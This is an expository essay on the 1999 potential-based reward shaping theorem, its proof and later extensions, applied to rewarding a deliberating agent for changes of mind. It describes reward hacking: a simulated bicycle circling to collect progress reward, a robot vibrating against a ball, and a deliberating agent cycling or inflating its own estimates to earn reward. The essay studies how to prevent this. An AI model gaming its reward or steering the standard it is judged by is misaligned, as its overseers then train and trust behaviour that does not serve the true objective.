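An agent rewarded for changing its mind can collect the reward twice by switching to another choice and then switching back. Designers of learning machines had already run into the same problem when they rewarded agents for movements in the world. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which pseudorewards can never cause it.

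### A bicycle and a soccer robot

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal, learning both skills at once. A beginner that keeps falling over will almost never reach a distant goal by luck, so it would learn very little from a reward for arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore borrowed shaping from behavioural psychology, in which a trainer teaches an animal a difficult trick by rewarding small steps towards it. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal.

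The first experiments did not penalise the agent for riding away from the goal, so it kept circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres and earned reward for doing so. Klassen (2016) quotes the original account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 theorem.

Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the agent earns 1 for every metre of progress, with no penalty for moving away. Riding straight there earns 1,000. If the agent instead rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets 60 metres closer during half of each lap and 60 metres further away during the other half, so each lap earns 60. After 17 laps it has earned 1,020 and is back where it started, and it can keep earning this way until the episode ends.

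In the soccer case, the designers rewarded a robot for touching the ball because possession matters in the game. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as it could. Each new touch earned a reward, and losing contact in between brought no penalty, so the robot had no reason to take the ball anywhere.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) presented the theorem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* at the International Conference on Machine Learning, where the bicycle paper had appeared a year earlier. They traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to pseudorewards of the wrong form. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) names the circling bicycle as the failure that motivated the theorem.

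### One lap in numbers

A small version of the bicycle problem, adapted from one of Klassen's, shows what form the internal reward should take. The bicycle starts at X and can ride to Y and then to Z. From Z it can either enter the goal, which gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode, or ride back to X. Every other move gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The best route is X, Y, Z, goal, with a return of −1 − 1 + 100 = 98. Each lap before entering the goal lowers the return by 3.

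If the bicycle also gets a bonus of 3 for each move that makes progress (X to Y and Y to Z), but not for the move from Z back to X, the total reward for a lap rises from −3 to 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. The direct route gives a total reward of 104, so a bicycle that never enters the goal has collected more after 35 laps.

Suppose instead that the designer attaches a number to each place, the potential Φ, and pays the agent the change in Φ on every move. Let Φ be −6 at X, −3 at Y, and 0 at both Z and the goal. The moves from X to Y and from Y to Z still pay a pseudoreward of 3 each, but the move from Z back to X now pays −6. Over a whole lap the pseudorewards are

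(Φ(Y) − Φ(X)) + (Φ(Z) − Φ(Y)) + (Φ(X) − Φ(Z)) = 3 + 3 − 6 = 0

Every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the potentials cancel. The total reward for the lap is −3, the same as under the true reward.

| Route | True reward | With a bonus for progress | With a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 98 | 104 | 104 |
| One lap, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 101 |
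| Ten laps, then the goal | 68 | 134 | 74 |

The bonus makes longer rides look better, while the potential adds exactly 6 to the true reward of every route that ends at the goal, so those routes stay in the same order.

This cancellation works for a path of any length. The pseudorewards along a path from state s₀ to state s_T form a telescoping sum, in which the middle terms cancel, so they add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) whatever route the agent took. In the soccer case, the designers could have set Φ to 1 when the robot was in contact with the ball and 0 when it was not. Each touch would still have earned a reward of 1, but each loss of contact would have earned a reward of −1, so vibrating would have earned nothing overall.

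Discounting needs a small correction. If γ is 0.9 and the designer still pays the plain change in potential, the lap's pseudorewards are worth 3 + 0.9 × 3 − 0.81 × 6 = 0.84. The charge for going back comes last, so discounting shrinks it the most, and the bicycle gains a little from the lap. Ng and colleagues therefore use

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the move and s′ the state after it. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, write out the total for a path of T steps, which is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change its starting state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for everything it might do. If the path goes on for ever, the other term shrinks to zero, provided Φ is bounded.

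If an episode ends, the potential of its final state must be zero, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Suppose the bicycle could also stop at a café next to Z, where the episode would end with a reward of 90. With a potential of 20 at the café and 0 at the goal, stopping at the café from Z would give a training reward of 90 + 20 = 110, compared with 100 for reaching the goal. The episode would end before any later move could take back the 20, so the agent would learn to stop at the café.

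### The theorem and its proof

The theorem also holds when chance affects where each action leads. For any Markov decision process with reward R, and any function Φ that gives each state a number, adding F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

The proof starts from Q\*(s, a), the action-value function of an optimal policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which breaks the return into the next reward and the best that can follow it:

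Q\*(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

The average E runs over the states s′ that the action might lead to, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s′) and take it away again, putting the subtraction inside the maximum. This is allowed because Φ(s′) doesn't depend on a′, so subtracting it lowers every candidate by the same amount. The result is

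Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the pseudoreward F. Writing Q̂(s, a) for Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) gives

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R + F(s, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the problem with the pseudorewards added. Only one function satisfies it, so Q̂ is the optimal action-value function of the new problem. The pseudorewards therefore lower the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the action with the highest value does not change.

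Suppose the bicycle at Y could also turn back to X for a reward of −1. Under the true reward, riding on to Z is worth −1 + 100 = 99 and turning back is worth −1 + 98 = 97. With the potential added, riding on is worth 2 + 100 = 102. Turning back is worth −1 − 3 + 104 = 100, because it loses 3 in potential and X is now worth 104. Both values have gone up by 3 because Φ(Y) is −3, so riding on is still better by 2.

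The same shift occurs for any fixed policy, not only the best one, so a policy whose expected return is 2 below the best under the true reward is also exactly 2 below the best with the pseudorewards. This is useful because learning programs usually find a good policy rather than a perfect one, and a policy that is nearly optimal in training is equally close to optimal on the true objective.

When γ is 1, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches a final state with probability 1, and that this state has a potential of zero. The bicycle at X, Y and Z breaks the first condition because it can circle forever. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling over on each move, ending the episode, the condition would hold. The progress bonus would still be harmful, because circling would earn an average of 1 per move for about 1,000 moves, or about 1,000 in total.

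The guarantee holds for any Φ, even a badly chosen one. If a designer gave the highest potentials to the places furthest from the goal, the best policy would stay the same, but the agent might take much longer to find it.

### Whether anything else would work

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. If F cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any potential Φ, there are transition probabilities and a reward function for which no policy that is optimal with F added to the reward is optimal without it.

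Jenner and colleagues explain the reason by analogy with physics. The energy needed to lift a weight against gravity depends only on the starting and final heights, not on the path. Potential-based pseudorewards are also path-independent in this way, and Jenner and colleagues prove that no others are. Any other F adds up to different totals along some two paths from the same state. Suppose F adds up to 5 along a northern route and 2 along a southern one. If the agent must choose between these routes and the true reward is higher by 1 on the southern one, an agent trained with F would wrongly prefer the northern route by 5 − 2 − 1 = 2.

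A bonus for a particular action fails in the same way. Suppose the bicycle can go from Y to Z with or without ringing its bell, and the designer adds a reward of 0.5 for ringing. If ringing lowers the true reward by 0.1, the agent will still ring every time. No potential could produce this bonus, because the bicycle goes from Y to Z in both cases.

The converse claims only that every other pseudoreward is harmful in some problem, not in every problem. For example, a bonus of 0.5 for progress is not the change in any potential, because it adds up to 1 over a lap instead of 0. But in the small bicycle problem, the total reward for a lap with this bonus would be −0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = −2, and the best policy would still be to ride straight to the goal. The bonus is safe there because it is smaller than the penalty for a move. If the penalty were 0.2 instead of 1, the total reward for a lap would be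 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the bicycle would circle again.

For a single known problem, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe exactly which changes to the reward are harmless. A new reward R′ keeps the same set of optimal policies if there is some function Ψ for which

E[ R′ + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

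for every action in every state, with equality for the actions that were optimal under the old reward and for no others. Ψ acts as the value function for the new reward, so the condition requires the same actions to come out best as before. This allows many more changes than potentials do. However, a designer who wants to check the condition has to know which actions were optimal, and that is what the agent is being trained to find out.

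A designer usually knows something about a problem without having solved it. They might know that a robot moves on a grid, one square at a time, but not where the walls are. The original converse doesn't cover this case because it assumes that any state might follow any other. Jenner and colleagues extend it, showing that potential-based pseudorewards are still the only ones certain to be safe, as long as the designer can't rule out that the agent can choose between the possible next states. To use any other kind safely, the designer needs more detailed knowledge, such as how the bonus compares with the penalty for a move.

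### How much faster the agent learns

The theorem guarantees that the agent is learning the right behaviour, but not that it learns any faster. Ng and colleagues tested the learning speed on a square grid, with the agent starting in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. The agent can try to move north, south, east or west, which succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise it moves in a random direction. Each step gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting, so the best policy reaches the goal in the fewest steps on average.

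Their potential was a rough estimate of the optimal value function. When the agent tries to move towards the goal, it makes about 0.8 squares of progress on average, because the random moves take it closer about as often as they take it further away. It therefore needs about one step for every 0.8 squares of distance:

Φ₀(s) = −(distance from s to the goal) / 0.8

Distance is measured in squares along the grid, not in a straight line. On a 10 by 10 grid, the start is 18 squares from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. Ng and colleagues compared learning with Φ₀, half of Φ₀, and no pseudorewards, and reported that such potentials can substantially reduce learning time.

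The reward for a single step explains why. With Φ₀, moving one square closer to the goal gives a reward of −1 + 1.25 = 0.25, and moving one square further away gives −2.25. When the agent tries to move towards the goal, it gets closer about 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 2.25 = 0. When it tries to move away, the average is 0.1 × 0.25 − 0.9 × 2.25 = −2.

| Pseudorewards | Average reward for trying to move closer | Average reward for trying to move away | Difference |
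|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| From half of Φ₀ | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| From Φ₀ | 0 | −2 | 2 |

An agent that tries to move away from the goal ends up 1.6 squares further from it, on average, than one that tries to move toward it, and needs 1.6 / 0.8 = 2 more steps to make up for it. Without pseudorewards, the immediate reward is the same for both choices, and the agent learns the difference only after it has reached the goal many times and worked backwards. Pseudorewards based on Φ₀ include the full difference in the immediate reward, while those based on half of Φ₀ include half of it.

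In general, the best potential is the optimal value function itself, V\*. Since the pseudorewards lower the value of every state by its potential, setting Φ to V\* gives every state a value of exactly 0. The best actions also have a value of 0, and any other action has a negative value equal to the return it loses. The agent then never needs to look further than its next reward. In the small bicycle problem, V\* is 98 at X, 99 at Y, 100 at Z and 0 at the goal once the episode has ended. With these potentials, each move on the direct route gives a reward of 0, including the last, where a drop of 100 in potential cancels the reward of 100. Riding from Z back to X immediately gives −1 − 2 = −3, the full loss from the lap.

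A designer who knew V\* would not need to train the agent, so in practice the potential has to be a guess. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, warns that a poorly chosen potential can lead to poor learning performance. If the designer reversed the sign of Φ₀ on the grid, trying to move closer would give an average reward of −2 and trying to move away would give 0. The best policy would not change, but the agent would have to learn it even though the rewards on almost every step favoured moving away. Guessing is easy on the grid because the designer knows where the goal is and there are no walls. It is harder in a maze, where the square nearest the goal may be a dead end.

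Ng and colleagues also tried a version of the grid in which the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Here they used a potential that depends on how many flags the agent has collected:

Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

In this formula n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps the task takes. The flags divide the task into five stages, and the 0.5 is there because the agent is, on average, halfway through its current stage. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36, rises by 8 with each flag to −4, and reaches 0 at the goal. The agent gets a pseudoreward of 8 for each flag but no guidance on the way to it. Ng and colleagues compared this potential with a more finely tuned estimate of the value function and with learning without pseudorewards.

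In this task two visits to the same square can have different potentials, because the agent may have collected more flags by the second visit. Ng and colleagues therefore included the flags collected so far in the state. If the state had been only the agent's position, Φ₀ would not have been a function of it, and the theorem would not have applied. For an agent that is thinking, the potential must also be a function of the state, which is everything the agent has learned from its computations so far.

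## Applying the 1999 condition to changes of mind

The 1999 theorem covers every Markov decision process, including deliberation, in which the states are belief states and the actions are computations. Hay's thesis includes a method for giving metalevel shaping rewards to a program that learns to control its own search in the board game Hex.

To use the theorem, a designer has to assign a potential to every belief state. A natural choice is m(b), the estimated value of the preferred action, since that is what the agent expects to get if it stops thinking now. Deliberation has no discounting, so the pseudoreward for a computation is the change in m. This is very close to rewarding the agent for the estimated gain from a change of mind, but the change-of-mind reward lets the agent accumulate reward by cycling through the same belief states, and the change in m does not.

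### Two rewards for one change of mind

Suppose a computation takes the agent from belief state b to b′, and its preferred action from a to a′, which may be the same action. Write v(a, b) for the estimated value of action a in belief state b. The two rewards are

switch reward = v(a′, b′) − v(a, b′)

potential reward = v(a′, b′) − v(a, b)

The switch reward is another name for the estimated gain. It can't be negative, because a′ is the action with the highest estimate in b′. The potential reward compares the new estimate of the new preferred action with the agent's earlier estimate of the old one. It is negative when the agent lowers its estimate of the old preferred action and no other action's new estimate is as high as that earlier estimate.

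In the running example, A starts at 0.6 and B stays at 0.5. One computation lowers A to 0.4 and the next restores it.

| Computation | Preferred action | Switch reward | Potential reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A falls from 0.6 to 0.4 | changes from A to B | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 |
| A rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | changes from B to A | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Whole loop | A, as before | 0.2 | 0 |

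After a hundred loops, the switch rewards add up to 20. Subtracting the penalty of 2 for computing leaves the agent with a net reward of 18, although no action in the example is worth more than 1 and its decision is the same as at the start. With the potential reward, its net reward is −2, which is exactly the penalty for the wasted computation. The potential rewards form a telescoping sum, so over any N computations they add up to m(b_N) − m(b_0), however often the agent changed its mind.

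### When the two rewards agree

Subtracting one definition from the other gives

potential reward = switch reward + [ v(a, b′) − v(a, b) ]

The term in brackets is the change in the estimate for the old preferred action. If a computation evaluates only a rival action, that estimate does not change and the two rewards are equal. They differ only when the agent re-examines the action it already prefers, as in the first step of the loop, where the term is −0.2.

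The agent's estimates are coherent if the average of the next estimate always equals the current one, for every action and whichever computation the agent chooses. The term in brackets then averages zero, so the two rewards have the same average for every computation in every belief state. For example, suppose a computation moves the estimate for A from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8 with equal probability. The switch reward is 0.1 if the estimate falls and 0 if it rises, while the potential reward is −0.1 if it falls and 0.2 if it rises. Both rewards average 0.05.

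The agreement extends to whole episodes. The agent decides what to compute and when to stop from its belief state, without seeing the next result, so it can't select steps where the term in brackets will be favourable. Under any policy that eventually stops, the average total of the switch rewards is therefore the average of m(b_N) − m(b_0). If the agent receives only the switch rewards minus c per computation, its average return is the true objective minus m(b_0), the agent's starting estimate of 0.6. This subtraction is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change which one is best.

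Coherence also limits how often an agent can loop. The final m(b_N) cannot exceed 1, so the switch rewards total at most 0.4 on average. Each loop earns 0.2 in switch rewards, so a coherent agent loops at most twice on average, however long it thinks.

Hay and colleagues define an action's estimate as its expected value given all the results so far, which makes the estimates coherent. If an agent has simulated A three times with two successes, its estimate is 3/5. Another success would raise the estimate to 4/6, and a failure would lower it to 3/6. The agent expects success with probability 3/5, so its expected next estimate is 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5, the same as its current estimate.

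The loop shows that no potential could produce the switch reward. By the converse of the theorem, such a pseudoreward leads to a suboptimal policy in some problem, but coherent deliberation is not one of those problems. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, observes that a pseudoreward not derived from a potential can still preserve the best policy if the designer fits it to the problem's transition probabilities. The switch reward fits the transition probabilities of deliberation as long as the agent's estimates are coherent.

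A designer might still prefer the switch reward because it is less noisy. When A moves to 0.4 or 0.8, the switch reward typically differs from its average by 0.05 and the potential reward by 0.15. Estimating the average to within 0.01 takes about 25 such computations with the switch reward and about 225 with the potential reward.

Neither reward includes the value of a computation that is useful only because another might follow. On average, the potential reward minus c is the one-step value of a computation as Callaway and colleagues define it, so an agent that always chose the highest immediate reward would stop too early. In the earlier example, where each computation moves B up or down by 0.09, the first computation leaves m at 0.6 whichever way B moves.

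The optimal value function would be a better potential here. If the agent may compute at most twice, this function is 0.605 at the start, 0.63 if B rises to 0.59, and 0.6 if B falls. After subtracting the cost of computing, the agent would gain 0.015 when B rises and lose 0.015 when it falls, so it would learn immediately that the first result matters.

### Biased and steerable estimates

Coherence has to hold for the results that actually occur in training, but an agent may be wrong about how often they occur. Suppose it believes that A is equally likely to move to 0.4 or 0.8, but A moves to 0.8 two-thirds of the time. The switch reward now averages 0.033 and the potential reward 0.1. The difference, 0.067, is the predictable upward drift in the estimate for A. Here it is the potential reward that is too high, because it rewards growing optimism about A as if it were progress.

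Over an episode, though, the potential reward limits how much the agent can gain from a bias. The rewards add up to m(b_N) − 0.6, so even an agent whose biased thinking makes it certain gets no more than 0.4. The switch reward has no such limit if an estimate swings back and forth predictably, as it can in a program whose evaluations depend on which player moves last in its search.

Forgetting could have the same effect. A planner with a small memory might find a flaw in plan A, switch to B, forget the flaw, return to A and find the flaw again. It could collect a switch reward each time it rediscovers the flaw and each time it forgets it. If the potential depends only on what the planner currently believes, forgetting the flaw raises the potential by as much as rediscovering it lowers it, so the planner gets no net reward for the cycle. It still wastes the computations, but training no longer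 encourages it to.

The risk is greater still for an agent that learns to seek out computations that inflate its estimates. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, studies a related case, in which an agent learns its own reward function while optimising for it. In both cases the agent's choices affect the standard by which it earns reward, so it may do better by changing the standard than by meeting it. An agent rewarded whenever it thinks a change of mind has led to a better action can therefore earn reward without meeting Russell's requirement that the action actually be better.

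### A fixed bonus misleads even a coherent agent

Coherence makes the switch reward safe because it limits the total size of the gains. It doesn't limit the number of changes in the same way, so it can't make a fixed bonus per change safe.

Suppose the agent knows that A is worth 0.6 and estimates B at 0.599. Each computation moves B's estimate up or down by 0.002 with equal probability, which is coherent. The two actions are nearly tied, and the agent should take A. Now suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.05 for every change of mind. The agent could keep computing while B's estimate is 0.599 or 0.601 and stop when it reaches 0.597 or 0.603. On average, it would then perform two computations and change its mind once.

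The agent's estimate for B ends at 0.603 a third of the time, so computing improves the decision by 0.001 on average but carries a penalty of 0.02. On the true objective, this policy is 0.019 worse than acting at once. In training, the bonus of 0.05 makes it 0.031 better. With the switch reward, each change would earn only 0.001, so the agent would not compute.

If the designer made the bonus smaller than the penalty for a computation, the agent could no longer gain by switching back and forth between choices for ever. But it would still favour computations that change its choice most often over those that improve it most.

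### The payment at the end of deliberation

When the agent stops thinking, it leaves its last belief state b_N for a final state in which nothing more happens. The theorem requires that final state to have a potential of zero when there is no discounting. Stopping therefore brings one more pseudoreward, 0 − m(b_N), and the pseudorewards for the episode add up to

( m(b_N) − m(b_0) ) − m(b_N) = −m(b_0)

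which is the same for every policy.

This last payment is easy to leave out. A designer who thinks of pseudorewards as rewards for computations may see no reason to attach one to stopping, and a charge of 0.7 for choosing an action worth 0.7 looks perverse. But without the charge, the agent's total reward is

m(b_N) − cN + m(b_N) − m(b_0) = 2m(b_N) − cN − m(b_0)

The total reward counts the final decision twice and the penalty for thinking once. Dividing the reward by 2 doesn't change which policy is best, so this is the same as training the agent with a penalty of c/2 per computation, which makes it think too long.

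Suppose successive computations improve the average quality of the decision by 0.030, 0.012, 0.008, 0.006 and 0.004. If each computation carries a penalty of 0.01, only the first two are worth performing.

| Computations | Average quality of decision | True objective | Training total without the charge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.630 | 0.620 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.642 | **0.622** | 0.664 |
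| 3 | 0.650 | 0.620 | 0.670 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.616 | **0.672** |
| 5 | 0.660 | 0.610 | 0.670 |

Without the charge, the agent learns to perform four computations instead of two. The loss is only 0.006 here, but it can be larger when the improvements shrink slowly. Hay and colleagues' theorem gives a limit of 40 computations on average for the running example, which rises to 80 if the cost is halved. They also prove that when an agent knows the value λ of one action and can simulate another about which it knows nothing, the best policy never performs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations. If λ is 0.6, this limit is 21 simulations at the proper cost and 45 at half that cost.

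Grześ explains the general problem behind the bicycle example at the café. The potential of the last state stays in the total reward, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. In his example, for any γ above about 0.1, an agent learns to enter an end state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000 instead of one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10.

Grześ had earlier proposed giving no pseudoreward on the final move, but the 2017 paper shows why that is not enough. The states just before the end can also have different potentials, and the agent will head for the one with the highest. In deliberation, the state just before the end is b_N, and its potential is the agent's opinion of its own decision. Giving no pseudoreward when the agent stops deliberating therefore fails for the same reason.

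His rule is that the potential must be zero in whatever state an episode stops, even if that state has its usual potential in the middle of other episodes. The rule matters for training programs that cut an episode off after a fixed number of steps. Suppose a program cuts deliberation off after 30 computations, when the agent's estimate has risen from 0.6 to 0.7, and the designer forgets to set the potential to zero. An agent that never acted gets 0.1 − 0.30 = −0.20. An agent that does the same thinking and then acts also gets −0.20, because its final reward of 0.7 and the charge of 0.7 cancel, so training gives it no reason to make the decision. With the rule, the agent that never acted gets −0.90. Callaway and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by allowing 30 steps and requiring the last one to be a decision.

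Grześ shows that, without discounting, the end states may have a nonzero potential if they all share the same one, because every episode then gets the same extra amount. In the running example, a designer could set this shared potential to 0.6. The pseudorewards would then add up to zero, and the training total would equal the true objective. The estimate m(b_N) can't be the shared potential because it differs from one episode to the next.

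### Adding to the true reward or replacing it

A designer can add the potential rewards to the true reward or replace the true reward with them. If the true reward for stopping is the agent's own estimate, as in Hay and colleagues' model, the agent gets the same rewards either way: m(b′) − m(b) − c for each computation and a total of zero for stopping. The total is zero when the designer adds the potential rewards correctly because they include a penalty that cancels the true reward for stopping.

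Adding the potential rewards to the true reward differs from replacing it with them when the true reward is the real outcome, R. Adding them makes the final reward R − m(b_N), which is how much better or worse the action did than the agent expected. Replacing R omits this final reward, so the agent's return depends only on its beliefs.

Suppose the agent correctly values A at 0.6 and can take it at once. It can instead perform one computation that raises its estimate for B from 0.5 to 0.9, although B is really worth 0.5, and then take B. The table gives the average totals.

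| Training reward | Take A at once | Compute, then take B |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcome only | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Real outcome plus changes in Φ, with Φ = 0 at the end | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| Real outcome plus changes in Φ, without the charge at the end | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Changes in Φ only | 0.00 | 0.29 |

The first two rewards each favour taking A by 0.11. The other two train the agent to perform the misleading computation, even though the third includes the real outcome. If the designer wants to use changes in Φ as the main training signal, the reward at the last step has to include R, or the agent learns to raise its own estimate.

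Using the real outcome brings back the noise that the agent's own estimate avoids. An action that succeeds 60% of the time gives a reward of 1 or 0, so measuring its average reward to within 0.01 takes about 2,400 trials. The correction also comes late. In the table's second row, the agent gets 0.29 right after the misleading computation and loses 0.40 at the end. After a long deliberation, it would have to work out which of its computations had inflated the estimate. The potential rewards therefore solve the credit problem for computations with accurate results, but not for misleading ones.

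Sometimes nobody observes the outcome. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of someone in Dominica who donates to a malaria charity in Africa and usually never sees the result. A designer can then define the agent's reward as the expected value, given its beliefs, of the true reward it can't see. This preserves the agent's expected utility but not its Bayesian regret, which measures how far the agent falls short of a better-informed one. Suppose B is either certain to succeed or certain to fail, with equal probability, and A is worth 0.6. An agent that can't find out which takes A and gets 0.6. An agent that knew would get 0.8 on average, so the regret is 0.2. But if the reward for taking B is its estimated value, 0.5, the informed agent can't get more than 0.6 either. The regret then appears to be zero, and a designer who looked only at the agent's estimates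 would miss the 0.2 it could gain from knowing more.

Another option is to let the agent see its estimates without rewarding it for them. In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) trained a controller that decides, at every step, whether a simulated robot should plan for longer or carry out the next action of its current plan. In one of their two test environments, the robot crosses an area where radiation varies from place to place, and each step of planning or moving adds to its exposure. The controller learns only from this exposure, but it receives the planner's estimates as inputs, including one of how much exposure reaching the goal will involve if the robot stays where it is and plans for another step.

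An optimistic planner can mislead this controller, but the controller gains nothing by making the planner optimistic. To test whether one of these inputs was useful, Budd and colleagues replaced the estimate for another step of planning with the immediate cost of that step. The controller's excess cost over an ideal agent that needs no time to plan rose by 10% in their other environment, a racetrack where an obstacle might block the nearer finish line, but did not change significantly in the radiation environment. Their method suits problems in which costs arrive at every step, and helps less when an agent thinks for a long time before a single decision.

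## 2003 to 2025: how far the guarantee reaches, and the case against relying on it

The 1999 theorem compares the best policies with and without pseudorewards, and it assumes that the potential of a state never changes. A program that is learning to think fits neither condition well, because it may run out of time long before it finds the best policy, and its estimates change as it trains. Later researchers extended the theorem to potentials that change and to potentials that depend on everything an agent has learned. Others argued that an agent with limited computing power can do better with a reward that the theorem rules out.

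### Pseudorewards as starting values

In 2003, Wiewiora studied how potential-based pseudorewards affect Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. After each move, the learner adds the reward to the discounted best entry for the next state, then shifts the entry for the action it took part of the way towards that total. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives pseudorewards from a potential Φ with one that receives none, but whose entries for each state s start out higher by Φ(s). He proved that if the two have the same experiences, they change their entries by the same amounts at every step.

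Suppose the running example uses m(b) as the potential, and a computation raises B from 0.5 to 0.7. The learner with pseudorewards has entries of 0 everywhere. It receives −0.01 + 0.1 = 0.09, and adding the new belief state's entry of 0 leaves a total 0.09 above its old entry. The other learner has entries of 0.6 for the old belief state and 0.7 for the new one. It receives −0.01, so its total is −0.01 + 0.7 = 0.69, which is also 0.09 above its old entry.

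In each state, the two tables always differ by Φ(s) for every action, so the learners behave identically as long as their choices depend only on the differences between entries. Nearly all the usual rules work this way, such as taking the action with the highest entry most of the time and a random one otherwise. An exception would be choosing actions in proportion to their entries. With entries of 0.09 and 0.03, the learner would pick the better action three times as often as the other, but adding 0.6 to both, giving 0.69 and 0.63, would make the choice almost even.

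Giving a thinking agent the changes in m(b) as pseudorewards thus amounts to assuming at the start that one more computation is worth as much as acting now. Without pseudorewards, a learner whose entries all start at 0 tries acting, finds that it is worth 0.6, and has little reason to try anything else. If its entries start at m(b), its estimate of a computation's advantage over acting immediately first approaches the one-step value from the 1991 formula. As the learner updates its entries for later belief states, this estimate also comes to include the value of further computations.

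The result also explains why a safe potential may not speed up learning. Wiewiora notes that in tasks where the agent must find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the time to find it grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Even with the ideal potential, V\*, learning speed depends on the starting values. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* tested this on a 25 by 25 grid. With V\* as the potential, the best actions are worth 0 and all others less. If every estimate starts at 0, each bad action ties with the best one until the agent tries it. If every estimate starts slightly below 0, the estimate for the first good action the agent tries rises above the rest. But if the estimates start at −10, the estimate for a bad action worth −2 also rises above those for the untried good ones, and the agent may keep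 choosing it.

Wiewiora concluded that designers using a table of states should set the table's starting values instead of adding pseudorewards. Pseudorewards might still help when there are too many states for a table. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for an exact match unrealistically strict, and cites a proof that some kinds of shaping speed up learners that build a model of their environment.

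### Advice about actions, and potentials that change

A potential over states cannot favour one action over another when both lead to the same place, as with the bicycle that rings its bell. Researchers therefore tried potentials over pairs of a state and an action. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) gives the pseudoreward as

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the agent's next action. Along a path, the middle terms still cancel, but what remains includes −Φ(s, a) for the first action, which differs from one action to another. The learner has to add Φ(s, a) back when it compares actions.

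For example, riding on from Y is worth 99 without ringing the bell and 98.9 with it. If Φ is 0.5 for ringing at Y and 0 for everything else, the learned values are 99 and 98.4, and adding 0.5 back to the second restores 98.9. The advice to ring affects the bicycle only while its learned values are still rough. A designer could advise an agent that is starting to learn at the metalevel in the same way, using the 1991 one-step value of each computation as its potential, so that the agent tries promising computations first.

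Earlier proofs also assumed that a state's potential stays fixed. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, removed this assumption. Their pseudoreward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrives in s and t′ the time at which it arrives in s′. The potentials still cancel, because the agent loses on leaving a state exactly what it gained on entering it, even if the designer has since revised Φ. Suppose a chess program enters a belief state with a potential of 0.7, and retraining then lowers the potential of that state to 0.65. If the program loses only 0.65 on leaving, it keeps 0.05 for nothing. An agent that could influence the revisions might learn to collect such leftovers.

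This extension matters when training changes the program's scoring rule, so that the same search tree later gets a different estimate. Changes in the estimates during a single deliberation don't require it, because the belief state records the estimates and m is a fixed function of that state. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the 2012 result to keep improving a potential throughout training.

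In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method meant to keep any bonus from changing the best policy, which *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes. The learner treats the negative of the bonus as a reward, learns a second value function from it, and uses that function as a changing potential. If this worked, a designer could give a fixed bonus for every change of mind and let the method correct for it. But *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Behboudian and colleagues showed the method can change the best policy. According to Bahrpeyma, the correction that restores the guarantee also removed much of the method's benefit in their tests. Behboudian and colleagues' alternative leaves the reward unchanged. The advice directly influences the agent's choice of action, and this influence shrinks to zero during training,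 so under the method's conditions even misleading advice cannot affect the final policy.

### Learning as a decision process

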